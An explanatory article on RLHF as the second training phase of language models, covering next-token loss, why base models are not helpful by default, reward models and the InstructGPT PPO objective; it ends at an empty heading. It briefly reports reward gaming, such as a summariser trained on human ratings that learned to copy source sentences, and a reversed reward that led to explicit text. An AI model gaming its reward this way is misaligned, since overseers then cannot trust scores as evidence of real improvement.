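# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as the second training phase of language models

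## What are the two training phases?

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, is a neural network that continues text. Developers train it in two phases. During pre-training, the network learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, including web pages, books and computer code. During post-training, developers adjust the network so that it answers people in ways they judge good. The classic method for post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare replies, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write replies that the second network scores highly. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, brought RLHF into wide use in 2022.

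### Predicting the next token

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word such as "president" is usually a single token, while a rare name may take four or five. Given the tokens so far, the model calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. After "The president of the United States in 2006 was", a good model might give 80% to "George", a few per cent to "a" and almost nothing to "zebra" (these figures are illustrative).

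A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token. A program picks one token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until the model produces a token that marks the end or the reply reaches a length limit. Engineers call this process sampling. Because the choice of tokens is random, the same prompt (the text that a user supplies) can lead to a different reply each time. The model produces all its text this way, from poems to computer programs, and post-training does not change the process.

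The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the network turns its input into its output. Current models have billions or trillions of them. At the start, the weights are random and the predictions are useless. The training program feeds in a stretch of real text and checks how much probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token is "George", the error is large if the model gave it 1% and small if the model gave it 90%. In a procedure called gradient descent, the program works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have reduced the error, then moves all the weights a tiny step in the direction that reduces it.

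Each training step changes the model very little, but there are a great many steps. In *Lecture 1* of his course on RLHF, the researcher Nathan Lambert says that models usually train on 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, which laboratories select from ten to twenty times as much raw material. The model can predict "George" reliably in the sentence above only if its weights somehow encode who was president in 2006. Learning to predict words therefore also teaches the model history, grammar, arithmetic and a fair amount of programming.

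Researchers call pre-training "unsupervised" or "self-supervised" because nobody labels the text. In supervised learning, a person attaches the right answer to each example, such as the label "cat" or "dog" to a photograph. In pre-training, the right answer to each prediction is the next token, which is already in the text, so "self-supervised" is the more exact name. People still shape the result, since they wrote the text and engineers decide which of it to keep. But nobody tells the model during this phase which continuation would be most useful to a reader.

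### One prompt, two models

A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model. Lambert shows what post-training changes by giving the 2006 prompt to two models. One is Llama 3.1 405B Base, Meta's model with 405 billion weights. The other is Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, made by post-training that Llama model.

The base model continued with, "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush". Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* prints a fuller transcript, which goes on to John McCain, an executive order about faith-based organisations, a deadline in a law on internet gambling, a stray "search:" and some calendar facts about 2009. It reads like fragments of several web pages. Tülu 3 replied, "George W. Bush was the president of the United States in 2006." It then added the dates of his two terms and stopped.

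Both models produced the right name, so the fact was available to both, but they responded to the prompt differently. The base model continued the sentence fragment with the sort of text that might surround it online, as it was trained to do. Tülu 3 responded to the fragment as if it were a question.

One sample from each model is only an illustration, and the base model might have done better or worse in another sample. Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, used direct preference optimisation, a simpler relative of classic RLHF that learns from the same kind of comparisons without a separate scoring network. The contrast therefore shows the effect of post-training as a whole, not of classic RLHF alone. It is also sharper than it would be with some newer base models, which have often already been trained on selected material closer to what an assistant should write.

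### The stages in order

The recipe that became standard in 2022 has four stages, the first of which is pre-training and the other three post-training:

1. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text.
2. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write good replies to example prompts, and the model learns to predict those replies token by token.
3. To build the reward model, people say which of several replies to a prompt is better, and a separate network learns from their choices to give any reply a score.
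4. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes replies to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and gradient descent makes high-scoring replies more probable.

The people in the second and third stages are labellers: contractors, mostly, whom the developer pays to write replies or to compare them.

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. Lambert uses the example of a thermostat that tries turning the heater on and off, receives a reward when the room stays near the target temperature, and over many rounds settles on a rule, called a policy, that earns more reward. In RLHF, the policy is the language model, its action is a reply, and its reward is the score from the reward model. Most policies in reinforcement learning start out random, as Lambert points out in *Training Overview*, but the language model can already write when RLHF begins.

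SFT shares the purpose of the second phase, which is to make the model answer people, but it uses the method of the first. The model still predicts the next token, and its error is measured in the same way; only the text is different. The method changes at the fourth stage, when the model learns from scores for replies it wrote itself instead of imitating a fixed text. Some people therefore use the name RLHF only for the reward model and the reinforcement learning, while others use it for everything after pre-training. OpenAI uses the broader sense in its announcement of ChatGPT, where it includes SFT in RLHF.

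### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

RLHF was first developed for tasks other than language. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward as a formula or takes it from the score of a game. For a task like scrambling an egg, nobody has a good formula, and a bad one tends to produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what the programmer wanted. Researchers had tried using human judgement instead before, as in TAMER, a 2008 system in which people scored an agent's actions. But a learning system may need thousands of hours of practice, and no one can watch all of it.

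Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) got round this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* by training a network to stand in for the human judge. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The network learned to predict these choices, the system learned from the network's predictions, and the person then compared new clips. People judged less than 1% of what the system did. They compared clips instead of marking them out of ten because people turned out to be more consistent that way.

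The results were good on simulated robots and more mixed on Atari video games. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots nearly matched others trained on the true reward. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the method beat one standard algorithm at the driving game Enduro, where labellers gave credit for any progress towards passing other cars, but it never got past the first level of Qbert. In the best-known demonstration, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. No one had to write a formula for a backflip or demonstrate one, because people only had to recognise a good one. Helpful answers are similar in that they are fairly easy to recognise but very hard to define.

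Daniel Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019). They started from GPT-2, a language model small by present standards, and asked labellers which of four samples was best. For simple matters of style, such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone, 5,000 judgements were enough. Summarising took 60,000, and the model learned to copy sentences from the source text, which the researchers had not intended. Only 2.5% of the sentences in its summaries of news articles were new, against 96.7% in summaries by people. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and copied sentences are quick to approve and usually true. The researchers judged 29 of 30 such summaries accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the original GPT-2. They still thought the human summaries were better, but the labellers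 whose judgements had trained the model disagreed.

In the same project, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward while the team slept. Labellers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so by morning the model was writing only such text. The reversed reward had changed what the model wrote about but left its English fluent.

The next step was largely better labelling. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to summaries, mainly of Reddit posts. They hired about 80 contractors as labellers, paid them by the hour instead of by the summary, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking how often they agreed with the researchers. This time the labellers preferred the model's summaries to those the posters had written. According to OpenAI's account of the work, *Learning to summarize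 with human feedback*, a model with 1.3 billion weights that was trained on feedback also beat one with 12 billion that had only imitated human summaries.

Each of these models did one job. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to whatever customers typed into OpenAI's service for GPT-3, a much larger successor of GPT-2. Nearly half of the requests were for a piece of writing, and the rest included questions, brainstorming, chat and rewriting. They produced InstructGPT using 40 contractors and the stages listed above, and by January 2022 it had become the default model on that service. ChatGPT followed in November. OpenAI (2022) described it as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained by the same methods but with slightly different data, because the trainers now also wrote whole conversations, playing both the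 user and the assistant.

Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, traces the word "post-training" to OpenAI and dates its first prominent public use to the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. The abstract of OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits a "post-training alignment process" with making the model more factual and better behaved. The broader word was useful because RLHF was becoming one of several methods. Lambert now counts three: SFT, learning from preferences (which includes RLHF), and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces human preference with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

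### The usual summary

People often say that pre-training teaches a model to write and RLHF teaches it to behave. OpenAI has described the two phases more carefully. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, suggested that RLHF "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had. Its reason was that the new training used less than 2% of the computing and data used in pre-training. *GPT-4*, OpenAI's announcement of its next major model, went further and said that the model's capabilities "seem to come primarily from the pre-training process", while the steering comes from post-training.

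The president example fits this summary well enough, since the name comes from the first phase and the manners from the second. But the summary makes two claims, and either could be wrong without the other. The claim that knowledge and skill come from pre-training would be wrong if the second phase can teach a model new abilities. The claim that conduct comes from RLHF would be wrong if the assistant's character owes much to the text the model read first. OpenAI qualified its own statement with the word "seem" and was describing models whose second phase was small. Lambert expects the summary to hold only for light post-training, and no longer for leading models, whose developers use a large and growing share of their computing for reinforcement learning.

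## Why does a pre-trained model not try to be helpful?

Pre-training scores a model on one thing: how much probability it gave to the token that came next in a real text. Write P for the true distribution, meaning how often each token really follows a given context in text of the kind the model learns from, and Q for the model's own probabilities. The error, or loss, on a single token is −log Q(token). Averaged over a great deal of text, it comes to:

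average loss = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

The entropy, H(P), measures how unpredictable the text itself is, and no model can reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q), measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative and is zero only when Q and P are the same. The best possible model therefore reproduces the true frequencies exactly.

This formula has no term for a user, a request or a good outcome. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) calls the text "passive data" because people wrote it and developers collected it before training began. The model never answers anyone during pre-training, so its weights cannot be affected by whether an answer helped.

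Suppose that the question "What is the capital of France?" appears in the training text mostly in quizzes, so that another question, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", follows it 70% of the time and the answer only 30% of the time (these figures are invented). A model that predicts exactly those frequencies has an average loss of 0.61, using natural logarithms. A model that gives the answer 95% of the time, as a user would want, has an average loss of 2.11. Gradient descent would train the second model to answer less often, until it gave the answer 30% of the time and another question the other 70%.

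### What base models write

Ouyang and colleagues printed some of GPT-3's outputs beside those of InstructGPT. One prompt asks, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more requests for stories: one about a child who wants to know everything about the games of the gods, one about a young man's adventure in a distant age, and one about a schoolchild whose imaginary friend makes time travel possible. The model had evidently picked up the language and the theme, but it wrote what might come next on a page of writing exercises. InstructGPT began the story, with the frog lost and exhausted.

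Another prompt shows a short Python function for calculating binomial coefficients (the number of ways to choose r things out of n) and asks what the list C is for. GPT-3 continued the prompt the way an exam paper would, with four options labelled A to D, each naming a different element of C that the list might store, without choosing one. InstructGPT answered that the list holds the binomial coefficients while the function runs, an answer the researchers describe as not quite correct.

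The prompts were chosen to show the contrast, but the outputs were not hand-picked. The paper also reports that GPT-3 answers the code question about half the time. That is roughly what one would expect from a predictor that understands the code and has seen such questions both in exams and on help forums. If it couldn't understand the code, it would hardly ever answer.

Newer base models still do this. *How language models are trained* (2026), a University of New Mexico teaching page, shows what Ministral-3-8B Base wrote in April 2026 after the prompt "List three causes of World War I." The French company Mistral had released this model, which has about 8 billion weights, four months earlier. The output reads like a page from a homework-help site, complete with users' ID numbers, but gives no causes of the war. It starts by saying that "greta r" asked the question on 20 November 2013, followed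 by the time of the last update, the heading "Answers 1", the words "Add Yours" and a line crediting an answer to "jill d". Mistral's post-trained version of the model treats prompts as requests, and its replies came with headings, bold type and numbered lists.

The comparison is imperfect because the two models received different input. The post-trained model received each prompt inside a chat template, which marks where the user's message starts and ends, while the base model received only the sentence itself. So the base model had no sign that a conversation was under way. The university also ran both models at a low "temperature", a setting at which the program nearly always picks the most likely token. At that setting, base models tend to repeat a phrase over and over. People rarely write that way, so the repetition comes partly from the sampling and is weaker evidence of what the model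 learned.

### Three senses of "a notion of helpfulness"

The frog, the list C and the homework site are evidence only about whether a base model writes helpful replies by default, whenever someone gives it a question or a request. They don't show that it has no notion of helpfulness. Base models are much better at representing what a helpful reply is, well enough to tell it from an unhelpful one, and at writing helpful replies when the context calls for them.

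### Helpfulness on cue

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) tried the simplest way of turning a base model into an assistant, which is to ask for one in the prompt. Before the user's question, they put about 4,600 words of example conversations, fourteen in all, in which an AI assistant answers people helpfully. The base model then continued the new conversation in the same manner, with no change to its weights. Without such a prompt, the models did not even keep to the format of a dialogue.

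Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain this as conditioning, in the sense that the word has in probability theory. A predictor has to allow for the different kinds of document that its context might belong to. The chance of a helpful reply is then a sum over kinds of document:

P(helpful reply | context) = Σ P(kind of document | context) × P(helpful reply | kind of document, context)

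With more invented figures, the 30% in the France example might break down as follows.

| Kind of document | Chance of a helpful reply in it | Probability after the bare question | Probability after fourteen helpful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz or exam | 5% | 60% | 1% |
| Forum thread | 40% | 20% | 1% |
| Conversation with a helpful assistant | 95% | 20% | 98% |
| **Overall chance of a helpful reply** | | **30%** | **94%** |

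The weights are the same in both columns, and so is what the model has learned about how each kind of document continues. Only the evidence about which kind it is continuing has changed. The sum describes what a good predictor's probabilities must be, but the network may compute them another way.

As Marks and colleagues stress, a model with such a prompt is still only predicting, and the most likely continuation happens to be one that people want. By the same reasoning, a prompt with fourteen conversations with a rude assistant should produce rude replies. Their example of prediction is a story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped write, in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue a story like that, the model has to represent both what would help Linda and David's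 reasons for not doing it. It needs both because the training text is full of people who help and people who don't.

Prompting has limits, at least with the models of that period. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's output to that of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples of instructions and good responses, labellers still preferred InstructGPT's output 71% of the time.

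### Base models as judges of replies

A base model might still recognise a helpful reply even if it wouldn't write one. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tested this on the base version of Llama 3.1 70B in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, using pairs of replies from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and responses. In one pair, a user wants a medium-level sudoku. The first reply says "Done!" and claims to have attached a puzzle, while the second explains that a sudoku has 81 squares and how to start solving one. The model has to label as true or false the claim that the first reply is "more helpful and harmless" than the second.

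When the researchers simply put the question to base models, accuracy was often no better than guessing on this task and on two others, about truthfulness and mathematics. This was so even though they used a carefully tuned prompt from the work of Askell and colleagues. They got much further by having the model label a whole set of pairs so that the labels fitted together, a method they call internal coherence maximisation. It works like this:

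1. A program labels a few pairs at random, typically eight.
2. It picks another pair and gives it whichever label the model finds likelier, given all the other labelled pairs.
3. It repairs contradictions, such as A being better than B and B better than A.
4. It keeps the new label if the set as a whole now scores higher. Early on, it sometimes keeps a label that lowers the score, so that the search does not get stuck.

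The score for a set of labels D is U(D) = α·𝒫(D) − ℐ(D), where 𝒫(D) is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model gives to each label given all the others, ℐ(D) is the number of contradictions, and α sets the weight of 𝒫(D) relative to ℐ(D). The researchers illustrate the idea with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Four ways of labelling these claims are consistent. But if a model has learned what people mean by "harmless", a "true" label for the claim favouring honesty makes "true" more likely for the claim favouring correct code, so the labelling that favours both gets a high score.

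The team then trained the base model on the labels it had produced and tested it on 933 new pairs, taking the majority view of four people as the right answer. It agreed with the majority 68.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% for the same model trained on human labels. The human labels were noisy, with only one person's opinion per pair, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. A score near 100% would be unrealistic on such a task, since the people who labelled data for InstructGPT agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

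No labels came from outside, so the model must have learned about helpfulness in pre-training. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It treats the pre-trained model as the best available approximation of the process that generated the text, and proves that searching for coherent answers amounts to searching for the simplest ones given what the model has already learned.

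People still chose the question, which was essential. In another test, the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way of knowing this, and the method did no better than guessing. The method can bring out what people in general mean by a word like "helpful", because the training text is full of that, but not what one person happens to like.

Llama's training text is not public, so it might have included the Alpaca data. Wen and colleagues address this partly with a second experiment on Anthropic's data, which the model cannot have seen. The base version of Claude 4 Sonnet labelled 5,000 pairs of replies, and the team trained a reward model on those labels, then used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant scored as well as one whose reward model was trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It was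 better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from the reward model for Claude 4 Opus, so their accuracy depends on the accuracy of that model.

Ordinary reward models provide similar evidence. Developers build them by taking a language model and adding a small part that turns its internal representation of a reply into a score. According to *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), reward models have performed competitively even when only the added part was trained, so most of what such a scorer needs must already be in the language model. This evidence is weaker than Wen's because some of the language models had already been post-trained.

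Base models have leanings about what is good. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a Gemma-based reward model gave its top scores to variants of "Love", while a Llama-based one, from the same developer and with the same preference data, favoured "Freedom". The researchers found the same split in two of the underlying base models, where Llama ranked words about achievement more highly and Gemma ranked words about relationships more highly. But giving "Love" a higher probability as the next word does not amount to a tendency to help whoever is asking.

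Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, go further and argue that any next-token predictor already contains a reward function. They use inverse reinforcement learning, which works out what reward someone's behaviour would maximise, and apply it to the writers of the training text. The resulting reward for a complete reply is α·log Q(reply | prompt) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, so the most probable reply to a given prompt gets the highest reward.

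This result doesn't give the base model a preference for helping. The proof that this reward leads to good judgements assumes that the writers were very good at pursuing the goal we care about. That may be roughly true of a collection of expert answers, but it is plainly false of the web when the goal is to help. When applied to web text, the method in effect recovers a reward for writing like the web. For the bare question about France, that reward would favour another quiz question over "Paris".

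The experiments do not settle the matter for base models either. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, the method picked the better reply 70.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the best specially trained reward model in the comparison. But it used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training. Li and colleagues used a base model only for mathematics, where training on its own reward raised its average score over five benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) later described a flaw in using a model's confidence as the reward for open-ended writing, a "triviality bias" in which safe, predictable text gets the highest reward regardless of quality.

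### Is the objective "misaligned"?

Ouyang and colleagues call the language modelling objective "misaligned", because predicting the next token of a web page is a different aim from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The teaching page from the University of New Mexico instead stresses that the base model "isn't broken" and is doing exactly what it was trained to do.

These views are compatible, because an objective can only be misaligned with some purpose. Developers do not want a text predictor for its own sake, as Marks and colleagues point out, but for the knowledge that accurate prediction requires. The objective suits that purpose very well, but it is a bad fit when someone types a request into the finished predictor and expects help.

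The distinction matters in practice because some bad replies are failures of prediction. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it wrote that the pumpkin would pull the cannonball in, since "a pumpkin is a strong magnet". Few people would write that, even as a joke, so a better predictor would presumably be less likely to. But a perfect predictor of web text could easily have written the frog reply, so better prediction would not fix it.

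In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) describe another mismatch. The loss scores one token at a time, while people judge the whole reply. They describe the signal from next-token prediction as "more orthogonal" to the goals of RLHF, meaning largely independent of them. Their main concern is that developers take a rising reward as a sign that the assistant is getting better, when it may not be.

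But "orthogonal" seems too mild for the default. In the France example, the loss works against helpfulness, since it would pull a model that answers 95% of the time back down to 30%. "Misaligned" is accurate there, and would mislead only if readers took it to mean that the base model has a rival goal and is refusing to cooperate.

### Why a larger model is no more willing

Ouyang and colleagues open their paper by observing that making language models bigger does not in itself make them better at following a user's intent. The loss formula shows why. A larger model with more text to learn from can only bring KL(P‖Q) closer to zero. As KL(P‖Q) shrinks, the chance that the model gives a helpful reply approaches the frequency of helpful replies in the text.

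A small model might answer the France question only 10% of the time, because it hasn't learned the name of the capital or what an answer looks like. A larger model would answer 30% of the time. Increasing the size further would not change the figure, because 30% is the right prediction. If a small model answered too often, a larger one would answer less often.

Size does improve the other two things. On questions that invite common misconceptions, the labelling method of Wen and colleagues did somewhat worse than training on correct labels with an 8-billion-weight Llama, but roughly matched it with the 70-billion-weight version. Larger models also make better use of cues in the prompt, including bad ones. Askell and colleagues found that without a prompt, larger models were somewhat better at picking the better of two replies, but also wrote more toxic text. Both results make sense for a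 predictor, since a model that predicts people more accurately can also imitate unpleasant people more accurately.

The 30% reflects the training text, which changes over time. The web now contains many conversations with chatbots, so a current base model may well answer the bare question about France more often than GPT-3 did. Apart from such changes, getting from 30% to 95% requires developers to choose different text for the model to learn from or to score it on something other than prediction.

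## How does learning from human feedback differ from predicting text?

OpenAI did both to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and the formulas it used at each stage show the difference.

### The loss for predicting text

For a text x with tokens x₁ to x_T, the pre-training loss adds up the errors on the individual tokens:

L(x) = −Σ log p(x_t | x₁ … x_{t−1})

Here p(x_t | x₁ … x_{t−1}) is the probability the model gave token t, given the tokens before it. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, also writes the loss as −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability of the whole text. The two forms agree because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, the whole text has a probability of 0.04, and the loss is 3.22 in both forms.

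The text-prediction loss treats all training text alike, so a model learns offensive language, private addresses and common falsehoods along with knowledge, as Korbak points out.

### Imitating good replies

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps this loss and applies it to text that labellers wrote for the purpose. For a prompt x and a labeller's reply y, it is:

L_SFT = −Σ log π(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1})

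π stands for the policy, which is the language model. The only change from pre-training is that the prompt comes first and the sum runs over the reply. Manning, the publisher of Lambert's book, says it is standard to leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to write responses and not queries.

Ouyang and colleagues had about 13,000 prompts with replies for this stage. Labellers wrote nearly nine in ten of the prompts, because customers of the original GPT-3 seldom phrased their requests as instructions. Later prompts came from customers trying out an early InstructGPT on a test page, which carried a notice that OpenAI might use their data for training. The replies averaged 38 tokens for the labellers' prompts and 88 for the customers'. Together they come to a little over half a million tokens, roughly the length of four novels.

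The InstructGPT experiments suggest that this loss poorly measures how well a model answers people. After one pass through the data, the model began getting worse at predicting replies it had not seen, but the researchers trained it for 16 passes because labellers gave higher ratings to the longer-trained model's replies. The paper doesn't explain why ratings improved while prediction got worse. The model may have grown overconfident, which greatly increases the loss but which a reader of a single reply may never notice.

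### From rankings to a score

In the next stage, labellers judged replies instead of writing them. For each prompt, a labeller saw four to nine replies, mostly from the SFT models. They rated each reply from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions such as whether it gave harmful advice, and then ranked the replies from best to worst. The researchers encouraged ties but later dropped them from the training data.

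The team collected rankings of four to nine replies for each of about 33,000 prompts, four-fifths of which came from customers. Ranking four replies gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the set contained roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons before the team removed ties.

The reward model learned from these pairs. It was a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion weights and a new last layer, which gave a single number, r(x, y), for the whole of reply y to prompt x. The model turns two such scores into a prediction about people:

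P(a labeller prefers y_w to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every reply has a hidden score and that people's choices between two replies depend on the difference between their scores (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, *Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023). Chess ratings work in much the same way. If the scores are equal, the model predicts an even split. With a gap of 1, it predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring reply 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, 95% of the time.

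The loss for one pair is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the reply the labeller preferred. If the reward model scored the preferred reply 1 point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31. If it scored the preferred reply 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31, and gradient descent pushes the two scores towards the opposite order. The researchers averaged this loss over all the pairs from one ranking and processed those pairs together. When they had shuffled all the pairs instead, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, because the same reply appeared in up to eight pairs.

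The reward model is still a predictor. Its loss, like the pre-training loss, is minus the log of the probability it gave to what a person did, except that the person chose a reply instead of writing a word. The objective stops being prediction only when the language model starts to train on the reward model's scores.

Only differences between scores affect this loss, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that replies written by the labellers averaged 0. A positive reward therefore means the reward model scored a reply higher than the average labeller-written reply.

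### Whose judgement it is

OpenAI hired about 40 labellers through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test that measured, among other things, how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings. Most lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three-quarters were under 35.

The labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The researchers split them into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labellers they had trained on. A reward model was therefore nearly as good at predicting a labeller's choices as another labeller would be, but that is not a very high standard. Because of cost, most comparisons had only one labeller, so the data didn't distinguish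 disputed cases from clear ones.

The labellers also applied criteria set by the researchers, who wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a chat room. While collecting training data for InstructGPT, the researchers told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, they told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, since these were what the researchers "really care about".

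Instructions like these can visibly affect a model's answers. When asked about the cannonball and the pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that the outcome could not be predicted accurately, listed the factors involved, and then said that the pumpkin might break. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedges like this partly because they asked labellers to reward humility about what one knows.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" describes InstructGPT as aligned to a particular group of people, and does not claim that it was the right group. Customers chose the prompts, and early customers came from a waiting list that OpenAI had started with its own employees. The team also hired new labellers who had not taken the screening test or produced any training data. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labellers did, so the model probably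 had not just learned the quirks of 40 people. But GPT-3 was easy to beat, and the new labellers came from the same two suppliers, so this check provides little evidence about questions on which larger groups of people disagree.

### Practising against the reward model

The last stage of InstructGPT's training used 31,000 customer prompts and no human labels. Each episode consisted of one prompt, one reply and one score. Lambert notes that this is much simpler than most reinforcement learning, where each action changes the situation the system faces next. The training ran for 256,000 episodes, about eight replies per prompt, in 500 batches.

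The score has to change the weights somehow, and gradient descent cannot work backwards through the random choice of tokens. Reinforcement learning gets round this by making each reply more or less likely according to how it turned out. In its simplest form:

change in weights ∝ (R − V) × ∇ log π(y | x)

R is the reward for the reply, V is the reward that another network predicted for that prompt, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in weight space that makes the reply more probable. If the policy usually scores 0.5 on a prompt and a reply scores 2, every token of the reply becomes more likely. If a reply scores −1, every token becomes less likely, including the good ones. Over many replies, the tokens that tend to appear in better replies become more likely.

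OpenAI used a refined version called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the policy can change at once. When a token's probability has moved by about 20% in the direction the reward favours within a batch, PPO stops pushing it further.

The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, was:

objective = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E_pretrain[ log π(x) ]

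The first average, E, is over prompts and the policy's own replies to them, and the second is over texts from the pre-training data. OpenAI set the constants β and γ to 0.02 and 27.8.

The term with β is the KL penalty, which compares the probability the policy assigns to its reply with the probability the SFT model assigns to the same reply. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, averaged over the policy's replies, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π‖π_SFT), the distance measure described in the previous section. Suppose the policy writes 100 tokens and assigns each one 1.1 times the probability the SFT model would. The log ratio is then 9.5 and the penalty is 0.19, so the change is worthwhile only if it raises the reward by more than 0.19.

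A larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started. The right value is hard to know in advance, and Lambert recounts in *Lecture 10* that OpenAI's 2019 experiments with GPT-2 adjusted it during training. The team chose a target distance from the starting point, and a controller raised β when the policy had drifted too far and lowered it when the policy was too close. Most later developers who kept the penalty went back to a small fixed value.

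The term with γ is the pre-training loss with its sign reversed. InstructGPT, the model that made RLHF famous, kept training to predict web text throughout the reinforcement learning phase, with eight pieces of pre-training text for every reply it wrote. OpenAI added this optional term to limit how much worse the model became at other tasks.

### Where the methods part

The table compares the three ways of training the language model.

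| Stage | Text the model learns from | What training scores | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Texts that people wrote for other reasons | Each token, against the real next token | Predicting text |
| SFT | Replies that labellers wrote as examples | Each token, against the labeller's next token | Answering people well |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's own replies | The whole reply, by the reward model | Answering people well |

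Training on the model's own replies matters because in pre-training and SFT the model always continues from text that a person wrote. It never has to continue from its own mistakes, as it must once someone uses it. In reinforcement learning, it encounters those mistakes during training and gets a low score for them. The training material also changes with the model, unlike a web page. A better policy writes better replies, so further training concerns the faults that remain. Developers can also ask labellers to rank the new replies, although most of OpenAI's rankings for InstructGPT were of replies from the SFT models.

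Scoring whole replies changes what counts as an error. If a labeller wrote "The capital of France is Paris", the SFT loss penalises a model that favours "Paris is the capital of France", even though the meaning is the same. Inserting a "not" into an otherwise perfect sentence is an error on one token out of many, but it makes the reply false. A good reward model would give the two correct versions similar scores and the false one a low score. According to Lambert, SFT gives the model a specific reply to learn, while RLHF shows it what a better reply looks like. However, a single score for a hundred tokens doesn't identify which token was at fault.

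Reinforcement learning can also teach a model what to avoid. Pre-training raises the probability of the real next token, which lowers the probability of every other token because the total must be 1. But it doesn't distinguish the tokens that would have been bad from those that would have worked just as well. In reinforcement learning, when the model writes a rude reply and gets a low score, training lowers the probability of that particular reply.

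Human feedback also provides much less information than text. A choice between two replies carries at most one bit, the information in a yes-or-no answer. A ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairs but at most 18.5 bits, because many of the pairs follow from others (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C). Even if labellers had ranked nine replies for each of InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts, the rankings would hold no more than about 610,000 bits, or 77 kilobytes. In pre-training, a token to which the model gave a probability of 25% carries two bits. At that rate, 300 web pages of a thousand tokens each would carry about as much information as that maximum for all the rankings.

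Most of the bits in a web page concern names, dates and turns of phrase, while the bits in a ranking are all about what the labellers wanted. Still, 77 kilobytes of rankings could not teach a network from scratch to recognise a good answer in any subject. They can be enough for a reward model that starts as a language model, because it already represents much of what people mean by "helpful". Reinforcement learning adds no further information about people, however long it runs, because every score comes from the reward model.

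### The ideal result

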